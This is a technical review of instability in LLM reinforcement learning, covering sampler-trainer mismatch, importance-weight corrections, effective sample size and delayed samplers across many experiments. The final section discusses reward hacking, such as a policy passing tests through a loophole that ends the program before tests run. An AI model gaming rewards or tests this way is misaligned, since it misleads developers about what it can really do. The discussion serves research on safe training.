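| *GLM-5*, with unrepeatable selection | entropy | fell sharply within a few steps, along with performance |
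| Guo and colleagues | sampler-trainer gap | widened gradually as training became unstable |

In this comparison, only reply length changed well before the collapse, and length can also grow because the policy has learned to reason more carefully. The count of extreme weights can also mislead. In Guo and colleagues' runs, fewer tokens fell outside the permitted range even as the average gap widened, so a developer watching only that count would have thought training was becoming safer.

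Logs like these record what preceded a collapse in particular runs but do not establish its cause. Gradient noise, reply length and mismatch often rise together, and any of them could drive the others. Longer replies raise Zhang and colleagues' measure of mismatch even if the gap per token stays the same, because the measure adds up the differences over the whole reply. Lowering the learning rate does not separate the causes, because it changes the entire course of training. Most published cases are runs that failed, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how often the same signals appear in runs that recover.

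### Truncating and masking

The most direct remedy is to remove the gap at its source by using matching number formats or repeatable routines. For mixture-of-experts models, developers can also use routing replay, which records the experts the sampler used and makes the trainer use the same ones. Zheng and colleagues tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model. With one update per batch, plain importance weights gave the most stable training. With several updates per batch, stable training required both routing replay and PPO's limit on probability changes. However, replay makes the trainer improve a policy with prescribed experts, which is not quite the policy that developers will use.

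Developers correct for any remaining gap with importance weights, which they limit by truncation or masking. Truncation caps large weights, while masking sets weights outside a permitted range to zero, which removes those tokens from the update. IcePop, which Zhao and colleagues introduced for mixture-of-experts models, masks weights that are too low as well as those that are too high. It applies this test only to the part of the weight that comes from numerical differences, and PPO's limit handles the part that comes from changes in the policy.

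| Original weight | Truncation at 2 | Masking above 2 | IcePop, 0.5 to 5 (Ring-1T) | IcePop, 0.5 to 2 (GLM-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and Liu (2025), in a companion analysis to *When Speed Kills Stability*, show that the variance of whole-text weights can grow exponentially with length. With a chi-squared divergence of 0.001 per token, their bound on the variance grows about 3,000-fold over 8,000 tokens. Developers can truncate these weights too, or mask whole texts. One version of masking uses the geometric mean of a text's token weights, so that it does not mask texts merely for being long. A 1,000-token text whose log-ratios add up to 5 nats has a total weight of 148 but a geometric mean of 1.005.

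These corrections have had mixed results. In *Every Step Evolves*, IcePop largely removed the growing mismatch in Ring-1T, and on a smaller model it scored about 6% higher than truncation, in relative terms, on a mathematics competition. The Ling Team acknowledges that numerical differences remain and could still cause instability. Zhang and colleagues tried several corrections on Qwen3-4B-Base, and only truncating token weights prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it but then failed more completely than the uncorrected run. In the December 2025 version of their work, masking tokens only slightly postponed the crash, and even the truncated run dropped clearly on one benchmark near the end. Adding the learning-rate schedule stabilised the masked run and improved the truncated one.

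IcePop's developers reported that the gap also kept widening under their own method. It grew dramatically when Guo and colleagues set the permitted range to 0.4–5, which they describe as narrower. They blame the use of one fixed range for all tokens. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the trainer gives it 0.5, the weight is 0.56 and the token stays in the update, despite the serious disagreement. A token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0004 has a weight of 0.4 and drops out, although the difference hardly matters.

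*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by capping the shift in a token's odds instead of the weight. If the cap lets the odds triple, a token with a sampler probability of 1% can have a weight of up to 2.9, while one with 90% can have at most 1.07. On three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the highest average over five benchmarks. Also limiting downward shifts reduced accuracy, which is evidence against masking low weights as IcePop does.

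### Limiting the divergence itself

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of PPO. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio of new to old probability is 100 and PPO blocks further increases, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability to other tokens, but the ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual clipping range.

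Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), estimates how far the trainer's distribution has moved from the sampler's at each position. The simplest version treats the vocabulary as two options, the sampled token and everything else, and takes the absolute difference between the two probabilities for that token. This gives 0.0099 and 0.19 in the examples. The software then drops a token's update if it passes two tests:

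1. The estimated divergence is above a set limit.
2. The update would increase it, because it raises a probability that is already higher than the sampler's or lowers one that is already lower.

*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) explains that updates should remain if they bring the two distributions closer together, however far apart the distributions are. A more detailed version of DPPO also tracks the 20 most probable tokens, but it performed about as well as the simple one. Guo and colleagues replaced IcePop with a similar method that computes the KL divergence in both directions over the same two options.

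Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could already solve, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. With plain importance weights, the mismatch between trainer and sampler grew until performance collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. Truncating the weights made performance collapse sooner, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B-Base. Qi and colleagues suspect that truncation mostly weakens the updates for rare tokens and so biases training. DPPO kept the mismatch low and reached almost perfect accuracy, but it also collapsed when they measured its divergence from the trainer's recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's.

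They also looked for the smallest change that would rescue the run with plain importance weights. It was enough to block updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 between sampler and trainer. Such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. The run still collapsed with a threshold of 0.8. This experiment is stronger evidence than a log because the researchers changed one thing and the outcome changed, but they tested only one small model on one set of problems.

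In larger experiments with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO remained stable while other methods often became unstable or collapsed. Even without routing replay, it outperformed methods that used it. Qi and colleagues also trained two chat models against a learned reward model, and DPPO reached a higher reward than GRPO in less time. A higher proxy reward could mean more reward hacking, but one of the models also did well on a separate test, with a length-corrected win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

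## Controlled tests of importance weights as a warning of collapse

Logs alone are not enough to separate the possible causes of collapse, so several experiments from 2026 changed one condition at a time. Some delayed the sampler by a chosen number of updates, and one eliminated the numerical gap between sampler and trainer. Some also tracked how uneven the importance weights were within a batch, which may give an earlier warning than KL.

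### Effective sample size

The formula for the effective sample size is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose a batch has eight texts, seven with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 8. The weights add up to 15 and their squares to 71, so the effective sample size is 15²/71 ≈ 3.2. Equal weights would give 8, and a single text with all the weight would give 1. Dividing the effective sample size by the number of texts gives the effective share of the batch, here 40%.

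If a text's gradient depends little on its weight, the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 3.2 texts. In a very large batch, the effective share approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the trainer from the sampler. Chi-squared grows much faster than KL when rare texts become more common, so the effective share can fall steeply while KL is still small.

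Long texts are especially fragile, because the weight of a text is the product of its token weights. Suppose the log-ratios of the tokens are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their mean must then be −0.0002, or the weights would not average 1, so the KL between sampler and trainer is only 0.0002 nats per token. The variances add up to 0.0004·T over T tokens, and the effective share is

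e^(−0.0004·T).

This gives 67% at 1,000 tokens and 2% at 10,000. A batch of 512 replies of 10,000 tokens each would be worth about nine replies, although the KL of a whole reply is only 2 nats.

Part of the result holds without assuming a normal distribution. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a general upper limit of e^(−KL) on the effective share, where KL is measured over whole texts. At 2 nats the limit is 14%, and the true share can be far lower, as in the example.

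Weights for single tokens avoid this problem. In the example, their effective share is 99.96%, however long the reply is. But they correct only for the choice of each token and don't account for the possibility that the trainer would seldom have written the text before it. A logged effective share of 90% can therefore mean very different things, depending on which weights the developer used.

### Delaying the sampler

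In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a sampler that could lag by up to k updates. The sampler received new parameters while it was still generating a reply, so one reply could come from several versions of the policy.

In the main diagnostic run, Qwen2.5-7B trained on competition mathematics with k = 10, 512 replies per batch and whole-text weights capped at 8, a cap that had delayed collapse longer than the other caps and masks tested. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. The KL between sampler and trainer rose sharply afterwards, and reward and held-out accuracy dropped abruptly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed in a similar way on school mathematics with k = 12. The paper graphs the order of these events but doesn't give the lead time in steps, so it is hard to say how long a developer would have had to react.

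Huang and colleagues then used the effective sample size to control training. In ordinary training with the AdamW optimiser, a common rule raises the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They applied the same rule to the effective batch size:

learning rate = normal rate × √(effective share / effective share without delay).

If the share falls from 100% to 25%, the learning rate halves. They computed the share from the uncapped weights, which matters because capping raises the effective sample size without reducing the mismatch between sampler and trainer. In the batch of eight, capping the weight of 8 at 2 raises the effective sample size from 3.2 to 7.4.

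Their method, variance controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), also changes the baseline that the update subtracts from each reward. The new baseline is an average of the rewards in which each text counts in proportion to its squared importance weight times the squared length of its gradient. Suppose two texts have equally long gradients, rewards of 1 and 0, and importance weights of 3 and 1. The ordinary baseline is 0.5, while the new one is (9 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The update then multiplies the first text's gradient by 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3 instead of 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5, so that text no longer dominates.

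| Task | Delay with VCPO | Accuracy, no delay | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, no delay | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

VCPO remained stable even at a delay of 128 updates, though delays above 10 gave no further speedup. The learning-rate rule and the new baseline each improved on capped weights alone, and using both worked best.

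These results make the effective sample size a useful guide to how large an update a batch can support. They do not prove that a drop in it starts the collapse, because VCPO also changes how fast the policy moves. A fixed learning rate a tenth as large also made training more stable, with a similar effective sample size, but learning was slower and accuracy lower. A policy that moves slowly stays close to its sampler, so its importance weights stay close to one.

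Huang and colleagues also tried a KL penalty added to the reward, using the k1 estimator and a beta of 0.001. At a delay of 12, it did not prevent collapse, and it lowered the best accuracy. Shah and colleagues, however, had stabilised delayed runs on other models with a penalty of 0.005.

*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) sets the effective sample size directly by raising every whole-text weight to a power α between 0 and 1. For each group of replies to one prompt, it picks the largest α that reaches a target effective sample size. For a target of four effective texts in the batch of eight, α would be 0.85, which reduces the weight of 8 to 5.9 and leaves the others at 1. At α = 0, all texts count equally and the correction disappears.

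At a delay of 32 updates, this method averaged 44.4% over five mathematics benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, against 42.3% for the best alternative. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were 18.5% and 16.2%. Both comparisons used three seeds. Tempering the weights makes training more stable but the correction less accurate, because the tempered weights correct toward a mixture of the sampler and trainer policies instead of the trainer policy alone. Their effective sample size also cannot warn of collapse, because the method chooses the tempering so that it reaches a set target.

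### Removing the numerical gap

The school-mathematics runs of Huang and colleagues mixed two sources of mismatch, delay and numerical differences. The researchers deliberately used an older type of GPU on which, according to earlier work by Liu and colleagues, numerical differences can cause collapse even without delay. Isolating the effect of those differences requires a run without them.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes such a run. The paper introduces VeXact, a sampler whose log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact uses the trainer's model code and adds numbers in a fixed order, whatever else is in the batch. This makes it somewhat slower, so the paper presents it as a diagnostic tool.

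The first experiment compared VeXact with vLLM using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch, so no sample was out of date. The model in the table is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model trained on mathematics.

| Reward | vLLM, around step 280 | vLLM, after the decline | VeXact, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Held-out competition problems | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

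The two runs differed only in the sampler, so the numerical gap must have caused the difference in their results, unless that difference was due to chance. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model also trained much more stably with VeXact.

The next result is less likely to be due to chance, because the researchers repeated the experiment with two more random seeds, a Llama model and another data set. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and four updates per batch. GRPO needs the old probability of each token, which the trainer can recompute or the sampler can pass on from when it generated the token. With VeXact the two numbers are the same, and the training reward stayed around 0.93.

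With vLLM, both ways of getting the probabilities failed. When the trainer recomputed them, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. When the sampler passed them to the trainer, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

KL was a poor warning in the first case. The k1 and k3 estimates of KL between the updated policy and the old one stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. These estimates used probabilities recomputed by the trainer, so they measured how far the trainer had moved but left out its disagreement with vLLM. When the probabilities came from the sampler instead, both estimates rose noticeably.

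The updates were nevertheless distorted during those 700 steps. The researchers split tokens by whether their advantage was positive or negative and compared each token's contribution to the loss under the two sets of old probabilities. Recomputing shifted the negative-advantage group more than the positive-advantage group. An average over all tokens can hide this difference.

Passing the sampler's probabilities to the trainer does not solve the problem either, because the trainer still improves its own version of the policy, while users will get the sampler's version. In the first ten steps of one test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage. With VeXact, none did, which is surprising because an update on one token usually affects others too.

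VeXact also served as a reference for checking how much a correction repairs. Truncating token weights and rejecting whole replies with a large accumulated mismatch brought vLLM's reward curve close to VeXact's. Rejection worked better when it was based on the disagreement between the two programs rather than the total change since sampling. All of these runs used mathematics problems. The study establishes numerical mismatch as a cause, but it did not track the effective sample size, so it did not test that measure as a warning.

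### How a delay feeds on itself

Li and colleagues examined why a growing lag and a nearly constant numerical gap have different effects. To separate the lag from the gap, the trainer must recompute the token probabilities with the sampler's older parameters.

A constant gap can still reduce accuracy. With an 8-bit sampler and no correction, the 0.6-billion-parameter model ended at 26.4% on the Countdown test problems, compared with 46.5% with an accurate sampler. Score centering, which subtracts the sampler's average gradient at each position, brought the result back to 46.5%. With a sampler that never updated its parameters, the same correction reached only 12.2%.

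The difference comes from a feedback loop. Let Δ be the change in the trainer's parameters since the sampler last received them, η the learning rate, g the correct gradient and b the bias that remains after any correction. Each step gives

new Δ = Δ + η · (g + b).

A larger Δ means a larger lag and so a larger b, which the next step adds to Δ. In some directions, the part of Δ that comes from bias therefore grows by a fixed percentage per step. At 10% per step, it would double about every seven steps. The numerical gap does not depend on Δ, so it shifts each update by roughly the same amount and does not start this loop.

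A stale sample can increase the lag that made it stale. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.5, but training has since lowered it to 0.05 because the token leads to wrong answers. The old sampler still produces the token half the time, so an uncorrected update pushes its probability down ten times as hard as it should. The importance weight of 0.1 cancels this excess, but score centering does not. In the runs that used score centering, tokens with negative advantages had an average lag of −0.66 nats at step 20, compared with −0.37 for tokens with positive advantages. Under importance sampling, the two groups had similar lags.

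Li and colleagues tested the loop by halving the learning rate. The new runs followed the old curves when measured against the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. Score centering moved the policy further than importance sampling did, and the gap grew partly with the square of that product. A bias of fixed size would have made the gap grow linearly.

Results from longer delays are consistent with this. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, varying the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronisations. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates. For example, if the largest stable rate is 0.000001 with 16 updates between synchronisations, it would be about 0.0000005 with 32.

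Above the boundary, runs collapsed once the learning rate times the number of steps reached a roughly fixed total. Halving the rate can therefore postpone a collapse from step 200 to step 400 without preventing it. A developer who stops watching at step 300 would conclude that the lower rate had solved the problem. Song and colleagues also found that the total differed between models, so a developer has to measure it for each set-up.

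### When importance weights stop helping

Importance weights can break the feedback loop only while they stay fairly even. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a sampler that kept its initial parameters for all 40 steps, and used token weights capped at 2. At step 11, the effective share of the tokens fell below one half. From then on, the policy moved away from what training with a fresh sampler would have produced.

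This distance is the KL to a model trained with a fresh sampler, measured on a fixed set of texts generated by the initial model and divided by the same KL between two independent runs with fresh samplers. A value of 1 means that the delay made no more difference than chance. The value was 1.4 at step 10, 24 at step 20 and 152 at step 30. The policy's accuracy fell from 33.4% at the start to 0.5% at the end.

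If the lag were normally distributed, an average lag of −μ nats per token would give an effective share of e^(−2μ), which reaches one half at μ = 0.35. At step 11 the average lag was only −0.15 nats, for which the formula gives 74%. The actual share was lower because a few tokens had very large weights. A developer who looked only at the average lag would have expected the share to cross one half at step 14, three steps too late.

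Copying the trainer's parameters to the sampler resets the lag to zero, so Li and colleagues did this whenever the effective share fell below one half. They tried it with capped weights and as part of a fuller method. The fuller method applies PPO-style clipping to only the lag part of the weight and handles the numerical part by centering. The table shows accuracy on Countdown after 40 steps.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, mean of three runs | Qwen3-8B, one run |
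|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.4% | 35.4% |
| Fresh sampler | 57.6% | 55.3% |
| Stale sampler, capped weights | 0.5% | 51.0% |
| Stale sampler, capped weights, resynchronised | 36.6% | 50.4% |
| Stale sampler, fuller method, resynchronised | 51.9% | 49.6% |

On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the fuller method needed only one resynchronisation per run, at steps 20, 35 and 36. Capped weights needed two to five, and one of the three runs still collapsed. On the 8-billion-parameter model, capped weights worked about as well without resynchronisation. VCPO reached 42.6% in the same test, less than plain capped weights, though each result comes from one run.

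These experiments deliberately used a stale sampler, even though copying the parameters took at most 1.5 seconds. A step of the fuller method took 113 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for ordinary training with a fresh sampler. Most of the difference came from the extra calculation with the old parameters, and about 19 seconds of it came from an avoidable step in the software. The method can save time only where generating long replies is the bottleneck.

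The researchers also tested a more realistic delay, in which the sampler received new parameters after every step but lagged by up to four versions. The fuller method reached 55.9% accuracy, close to the 56.8% reached with a fresh sampler. In a variant, the software held back any reply whose own effective share was below one half and regenerated it with newer parameters. This affected 68 replies in 40 steps, 0.3% of the total, and accuracy was 55.3%.

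### Collapses that the sampler's texts do not reveal

Without resynchronisation, the fuller method failed in two of its three runs on Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy fell below the starting model's, and answers shrank to about 26 tokens. Yet the KL to a normally trained model, measured on texts the old sampler generated, stayed at chance level.

The policy had changed on text that the old sampler rarely produced. When Li and colleagues measured the trained policy's KL to the starting model on the policy's own replies, about 90% of that KL came from tokens to which the starting model gave a probability below 0.001. Before the collapses, this share was at most 14%. It also correlated slightly better with lost accuracy than the KL on the old texts did, with a rank correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.74.

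The effective sample size can fail in the same way. Suppose the trainer begins half of its replies with a phrase that the sampler uses once in a million times, and otherwise writes as before. A batch of 512 replies from the sampler will almost certainly not contain the phrase. Every reply then has a weight of 0.5, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100% of the batch, just as it would be if the trainer and sampler were identical. The KL is 0.69 nats on the sampler's texts, or 0.002 per token for a reply of 300 tokens, but 6.2 nats on the trainer's own texts.

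The average weight does reveal the problem in this example, because it is 0.5 when it should be about 1. Developers who log the effective share should therefore also log the average. Sampling texts from the current policy is a more direct check, but it requires an up-to-date sampler, which a delayed system lacks between synchronisations.

Importance weights, like KL, depend on which policies are compared. When PPO's ratio compares the trainer's current policy with its policy just before the batch, the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, however old the samples are. In Li and colleagues' runs with a stale sampler, clipping this ratio gave no protection, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to zero.

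| Run | KL | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, delay of 10 (Huang and colleagues) | sampler-trainer KL rose after the effective share had fallen | whole-text share collapsed first |
| Qwen3-1.7B, stale sampler, capped weights (Li and colleagues) | only 0.15 nats per token when training went off course | token share fell below one half at the same step |
| Qwen3-1.7B, stale sampler, fuller method without resynchronisation (Li and colleagues) | normal on the old sampler's texts, despite two collapses | token share crossed one half at steps 20 to 36 in matching runs with resynchronisation |
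| Qwen3-1.7B, vLLM, recomputed probabilities | flat for about 700 steps while reward fell | effective share not measured |
| Qwen3-1.7B, vLLM, sampler's probabilities | rose noticeably | effective share not measured |

Importance weights warned of collapse better than KL divergence did in the delayed runs, where researchers measured both. There is still no such comparison for purely numerical mismatch. The evidence against KL in that setting applies to one particular way of computing it, and KL computed from the sampler's real probabilities did react.

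### No universal threshold

One half is a convenient threshold, but the evidence for it comes mostly from tests of token weights with one model on one puzzle. It would be far too strict for whole-text weights on long replies. Huang and colleagues used a reference share of 0.55 for training without delay in their experiment with tools, where replies could have up to 12,000 tokens. In their mathematics experiment, where the limit was 2,048 tokens, the reference was 1. A share of 0.5 would therefore be close to normal in the experiment with tools but a sign of serious trouble in the mathematics experiment.

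A very low share does not always lead to collapse either. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* measured numerical mismatch in a trained mixture-of-experts model and found a long tail of large weights. The average squared weight was roughly 23, so the effective share was about 4% of the tokens. Tokens with weights above 1 supplied 99.96% of the variance. Even so, Qwen1.5-MoE averaged 32.5% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with exact, uncapped weights, compared with 31.0% without correction. The paper does not track the share during these runs, so the share may have been higher for much of the training.

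Calibrated importance sampling, the paper's cap on the shift in a token's odds, raised average accuracy to 34.8%, compared with 31.4% for a fixed cap at a weight of 2. When the researchers lowered the fixed cap to 1.13, so that it affected about as many tokens as calibrated importance sampling (4.3% against 3.8%), accuracy fell to 8.9%. The fixed cap mostly reduced the weights of tokens the policy was unsure about, whereas calibrated importance sampling spread the bias more evenly. The calibrated run and the run capped at 1.13 would have looked almost the same in a log of how many weights each correction changed.

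The cap also needs a minimum value so that it doesn't become too tight for very confident tokens. Without this minimum, rounding in the stored probabilities triggers the cap, and average accuracy was 29.0%, worse than with no correction.

Most of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues stopped after 40 steps. The collapse that VeXact prevented in the mixture-of-experts model began only after 280 steps. A threshold based on a short run may therefore miss a failure that builds up slowly, and one based on a small model may stop a larger model's training unnecessarily. Developers can set their own threshold by recording the effective share over a few steps that have no delay, as Huang and colleagues did, and watching for a sustained fall from that level.

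### Healthy weights and a faulty reward

An importance weight compares two probabilities of the same text and does not involve the reward. With VeXact and an up-to-date sampler, all weights are exactly 1 when a batch arrives and the effective share is 100%, even if the policy is passing every test through a loophole.

A fall in the effective share does not indicate hacking either. Suppose a delayed sampler uses an approach in 10% of its replies, and the trainer has since raised this to 50%. Replies that use the approach have a weight of 5, the others have a weight of 0.56, and the effective share is 36%. These figures are the same whether the approach is a sound method of proof or a trick that ends the program before the tests run. Resynchronising the sampler restores the share to 100%, but training continues to reinforce the approach.

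More stable training could even lead to more reward hacking, because a run that would have collapsed at step 300 can go on optimising a faulty reward for thousands of steps. None of these experiments tested this possibility. They used mathematics problems and number puzzles whose answers a program can check, and their measure of success was accuracy on similar problems.
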